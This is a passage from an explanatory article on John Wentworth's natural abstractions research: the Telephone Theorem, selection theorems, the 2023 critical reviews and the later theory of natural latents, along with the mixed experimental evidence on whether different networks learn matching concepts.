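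The information that Mₙ carries about M₀, written I(M₀; Mₙ), is the amount by which knowing Mₙ reduces uncertainty about M₀. It cannot rise with distance, since each surface gets all its information about the toaster from the one inside it. It cannot fall below zero either, so it must approach a limit, and the loss from one surface to the next must shrink towards nothing. That loss is

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

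The right side is the extra information about the toaster that the inner surface would give someone who already knew the outer one. If it is zero, both surfaces support the same conclusions:

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

for any two states of the surfaces that can occur together. Now let fₙ(Mₙ) be the full set of probabilities that someone who knew Mₙ would assign to the possible states of the toaster. Then

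fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

The two surfaces contain different molecules in different arrangements, but a calculation on each gives exactly the same answer. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. The air carries information about the toaster only through this constraint.

A simpler example is a two-bit message passed down a line of people. Each person passes on one bit perfectly but has a 10% chance of flipping the other. After n steps, the chance that the noisy bit differs from the original is (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the original after one step, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten. The reliable bit still carries 1 bit. The total therefore falls from 2 bits towards 1, and the only constraint needed to stop it falling further is that each person's reliable bit equals the next person's.

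The equality only has to hold in the limit, which matters when a system makes many copies of the same information. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, and keeps doing the same with each new piece. Every cut adds an independent error of typical size σ, so no string exactly matches the one it was copied from. But the errors partly cancel in each generation's average length, which changes less and less. However many generations pass, the average remains as good a guide to the original length as a single measurement with an error of σ. Wentworth suspected, but did not know, that all constraints of this kind depend on averaging.

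According to *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Update*, Wentworth worked out early on the idea behind the theorem, that only exact constraints preserve information perfectly, but dropped it because it seemed useless for systems with any randomness. Two and a half months later, while considering a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realised that information must eventually stop declining, and that his earlier result describes what happens when it does.

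The theorem appealed to Wentworth partly because it replaces the slow averaging over noise with solving equations to find quantities that stay equal, which is still difficult but much more feasible. It also extends physicists' use of conserved quantities from change over time to distance in space, or to any other direction in which someone can draw nested blankets.

But the theorem doesn't limit how large the surviving summary can be, which was the question behind the 2021 grant. If the people in the line passed on a million bits perfectly, all million would survive, and nobody could summarise them in fewer. A reader raised the case of a century-old photograph of a distant star. Wentworth answered that the light and the photograph also pass through many layers, each preserving the information almost perfectly. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means that a lot of detail can sometimes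 survive many layers.

Another reader found the mathematics close to tautological, although the proof was not trivial, and pointed out a gap between the theorem and Wentworth's use of it. The theorem is about what can be learned about one fixed thing from surfaces farther and farther away from it. Wentworth concluded from this that most human concepts are estimates of deterministic constraints. The reader objected that people use a concept of something nearby to predict many different things far away.

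Wentworth spent much of the gap before the Telephone Theorem generalising the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, which describes when a short summary can replace a large set of data. For example, the mean and variance can replace samples from a bell curve. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* showed that if such a summary exists for a large system whose parts each interact directly with only a few others, nearly all of the system must follow a simple mathematical form called the exponential family. He hoped to use that form to store abstractions compactly, but his proof of the connection was wrong, and by 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false.

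### Selection theorems

Even a perfect account of which information survives would not show that AI systems learn it. Wentworth approached that problem in *Selection Theorems*, posted on 28 September 2021. A selection theorem describes what kind of agent tends to result from a process such as evolution, a market or AI training. He wanted such theorems to show what an agent's goals and world-model consist of, and how they relate to the physical system that contains them.

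One of his examples in *Some Existing Selection Theorems* is the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. Suppose people start with $100 each and bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, winning or losing whatever they stake. Someone who always stakes a fraction f of their wealth on heads multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Over many bets, the logarithm of their wealth grows at an average rate of

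0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

per bet, which is highest when f is 0.2. If heads comes up 60 times in 100, a person who always stakes 20% ends with about $749, and one who always stakes half ends with about $3. A person who stakes everything goes broke on the first tails.

Staking half raises expected wealth by 10% per bet, compared with 4% for staking a fifth, but a few extraordinarily lucky people account for most of the higher average. After enough rounds, the Kelly bettors will almost certainly be ahead. Wentworth liked this example because it predicts that people who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as the Kelly rule does, will come out ahead, without giving any reason why they *should* want to maximise it. The prediction assumes that they make independent bets one after another and can stake up to all they have.

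The result describes behaviour but not what produces it. A person who mechanically stakes 20% does as well as one who calculates the odds each time. Wentworth was most interested in showing whether selected agents have separate internal parts for their goals and their model of the world. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?*, posted on 1 October, he predicted that someone would eventually prove that agents evolve to reason with natural abstractions under a fairly broad range of conditions, and that their goals tend to be about natural abstractions too. Such a proof would settle much of the convergence claim without an experiment, but the post does not give one.

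A later reviewer called selection theorems the most promising approach in agent foundations and compared them to results about the speed of algorithms. For example, any method that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of n log n comparisons, whatever computer runs it. The reviewer hoped that selection theorems would likewise remain true as AI designs changed, but thought Wentworth had been wrong to build the programme around agents. A language model trained only to predict text is a powerful product of selection, yet it doesn't fit the usual idea of an agent, so theorems about agents might not apply to it.

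One of Wentworth's arguments in this area did not hold up under criticism. He had claimed that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because markets sometimes turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose a stranger offers one trade that loses Alice $1 and gains Bob $3, then another that gains Alice $3 and loses Bob $1. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second, although accepting both would leave each of them $2 richer. Nate Soares, who had worked on related ideas at MIRI, objected that two capable traders would accept both offers and settle up between themselves if necessary. Soares reported that Wentworth changed his mind during their conversation.

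The selection theorems appeared about six months after the LTFF's April 2021 payout, but nothing else connects them to the grant. EA Funds said the grant was specifically for testing the natural abstraction hypothesis.

### The 2023 reviews

In March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the natural abstractions work. Wentworth had published fairly detailed proof sketches for the Telephone Theorem and the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. About a year and a half later, the reviewers supplied the first full formal proofs, apart from some technical conditions in the second theorem. The central mathematics of the Telephone Theorem therefore held up, and the reviewers' criticisms concerned how much it showed.

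The reviewers' most serious complaint was that the theorems did not support several of the main claims. Wentworth had said it was basically proven that the world has small summaries at large distances, but the reviewers pointed out that no theorem dealt with the size of the summaries. He conceded that he had been overexcited. Because a few conserved quantities are enough to describe a gas, he had come to assume that exact constraints would be few in general. He accepted that this was arguably false.

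Wentworth also agreed that the theory relied too much on infinite distances. The reviewers gave the example of a spinning gear. Its speed matters to somebody a few feet away but not to anybody in another galaxy, so a theory of what survives at unlimited distances would discard it along with the jiggling of its atoms. The two-bit message has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the noisy bit is worthless after a hundred steps but still useful to a person two steps down the line.

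Another objection was that two systems can hold the same information in forms that are practically impossible to translate between. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original, but it is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. The Telephone Theorem covers the amount of information, not how hard it is to extract, but developers who want to find human concepts inside an AI system need to be able to read them. Wentworth said this problem had been his main subject for the previous month.

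The reviewers objected that Wentworth's abstractions depend on how someone chooses to divide up the world. They gave the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position gives information about the other's, but their midpoint and the distance between them may share no information, in which case nothing would count as an abstraction under his theory. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strong reason to divide the world into small neighbouring regions. The reviewers were not convinced, because physicists use midpoints all the time.

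The reviewers also worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. In April, September and December 2021, he had sounded optimistic about running experiments soon. Wentworth answered that he had done some fairly simple checks the previous summer on neural networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right theory. He thought it was too early to produce evidence that would persuade sceptics, because until he worked out the remaining details it was hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing. This is a reasonable defence of his method, but the 2021 grant was for testing the hypothesis, and by his own account he still could not say exactly what a decisive test should measure.

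Soares published a harsher review soon afterwards. He admired Wentworth's ambition and intuitions, but had found his technical ideas about natural abstraction "oversold and underwhelming" whenever he looked closely. He had questioned Wentworth about them for much of a journey that took about 36 hours.

Soares mainly criticized a successor to the Telephone Theorem based on redundancy, the idea that a natural abstraction is information a person could recover from many different places. For example, someone who forgot what one window looked like could guess a good deal about it from other windows. Soares found that the theorem applied only to infinite collections. He also constructed a case in which larger and larger finite collections did not approach the infinite result, so the theorem could not serve even as an approximation. He objected that he therefore could not use it to learn anything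 about windows, since there are only finitely many of them.

Soares had a similar objection to the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem. The theorem assumes that a short summary exists, but he wanted to understand why the world so often allows short summaries. Wentworth acknowledged in their discussion that this was a large gap and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

In his public reply, Wentworth said that their conversations took place when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak. He admitted that he had underestimated how hard it was to extend the results to finite cases, but doubted that this fully explained their disagreement. Another commenter, who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had never felt misled, because Wentworth always described the mathematics as tentative.

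Soares still favoured the research on balance. But he expected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a huge number of natural abstractions, and that the ones a mind used would depend on its design, training and goals. Praise from MIRI researchers had helped Wentworth get both grants, but Soares's review shows that support for him there was not unreserved. Soares shared the other researchers' interest in the subject and thought well of Wentworth's instincts, but he was disappointed by the theorems when he checked them.

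### Natural latents

Two months after the reviews, Wentworth's *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023) proposed a replacement for the Telephone Theorem as the basis of his work. By 2025 he and David Lorell had built the theory around natural latents, which do not require infinite distances.

Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A concept Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for someone who knows Λ, X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
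- Redundancy: a person could work out Λ from X₁ alone, or from X₂ alone.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a concept for the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and agree in all their predictions about those parts. If Alice's concept meets both conditions and Bob's meets at least the mediation condition, Bob can always work out the value of her concept from the value of his. Suppose he knew his concept's value but was still unsure of hers. He could learn hers by looking at X₁, and this would give him new information about X₂, since X₂ also determines her concept. But Bob's concept already accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so he can't learn anything new about X₂ from X₁. He must therefore have known the value of Alice's concept already. If both concepts are natural latents, Alice and Bob can translate in either direction.

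Wentworth and Lorell also proved that the natural latent conditions are necessary for such a guarantee. Alice's concept must be a natural latent for her to be sure that every such Bob can express it.

The two-bit message illustrates both conditions. Suppose two separate lines of people start from the same message, and X₁ and X₂ are what the last person in each line hears after ten steps. Both people know the reliable bit exactly, so it meets the redundancy condition. It narrowly fails the mediation condition because the two noisy bits still match about 50.6% of the time, slightly more often than chance. The reliable bit is therefore an approximate natural latent at ten steps, so the line doesn't have to be infinitely long.

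This result bears most directly on convergence, one of the claims Wentworth set out to test in 2021. It gives an exact reason why two minds with very different internal workings might still have matching concepts. It doesn't show that natural latents exist for most of the things people care about, that they are small, or that AI systems learn them. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that AI systems do learn them. A natural latent is the smallest concept that mediates between two parts of the world, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to use it when predicting one part from the other. It is also the largest concept that a system can recover from either part alone, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. Wentworth wanted to turn this kind of reasoning into a selection theorem.

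The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Alice and Bob still have to discover which of their words refer to which parts of the world. The translation may also be very hard to compute, so the reviewers' point about encryption still applies.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is an approach to convergence that starts from data compression. A compressed file is small, but a reader usually has to unpack all of it to answer a question about one part. Eisenstat studies how to organise information so that someone can answer a question by looking up only the relevant pieces, and shows that two people who organise the same data well enough in this way end up with roughly corresponding concepts. Like natural latents, this is a result about ideal ways of organising information, and whether trained AI systems come close to the ideal has to be tested by experiment.

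The experiments that Chan, Lang and Jenner had gathered by 2023 gave mixed evidence. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar internal circuits, and researchers can often match one network's representations to another's. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, acquired concepts that human players use, which is some evidence for human-compatibility as well as convergence. But a 2015 comparison of image networks found features that appeared in one network and not in others. Separate training runs of BERT, an early language model, produced systems that handled new tasks differently. Small networks trained on problems from group theory, a branch of algebra, learned different representations even when they had the same design and were given the same data in the same order.
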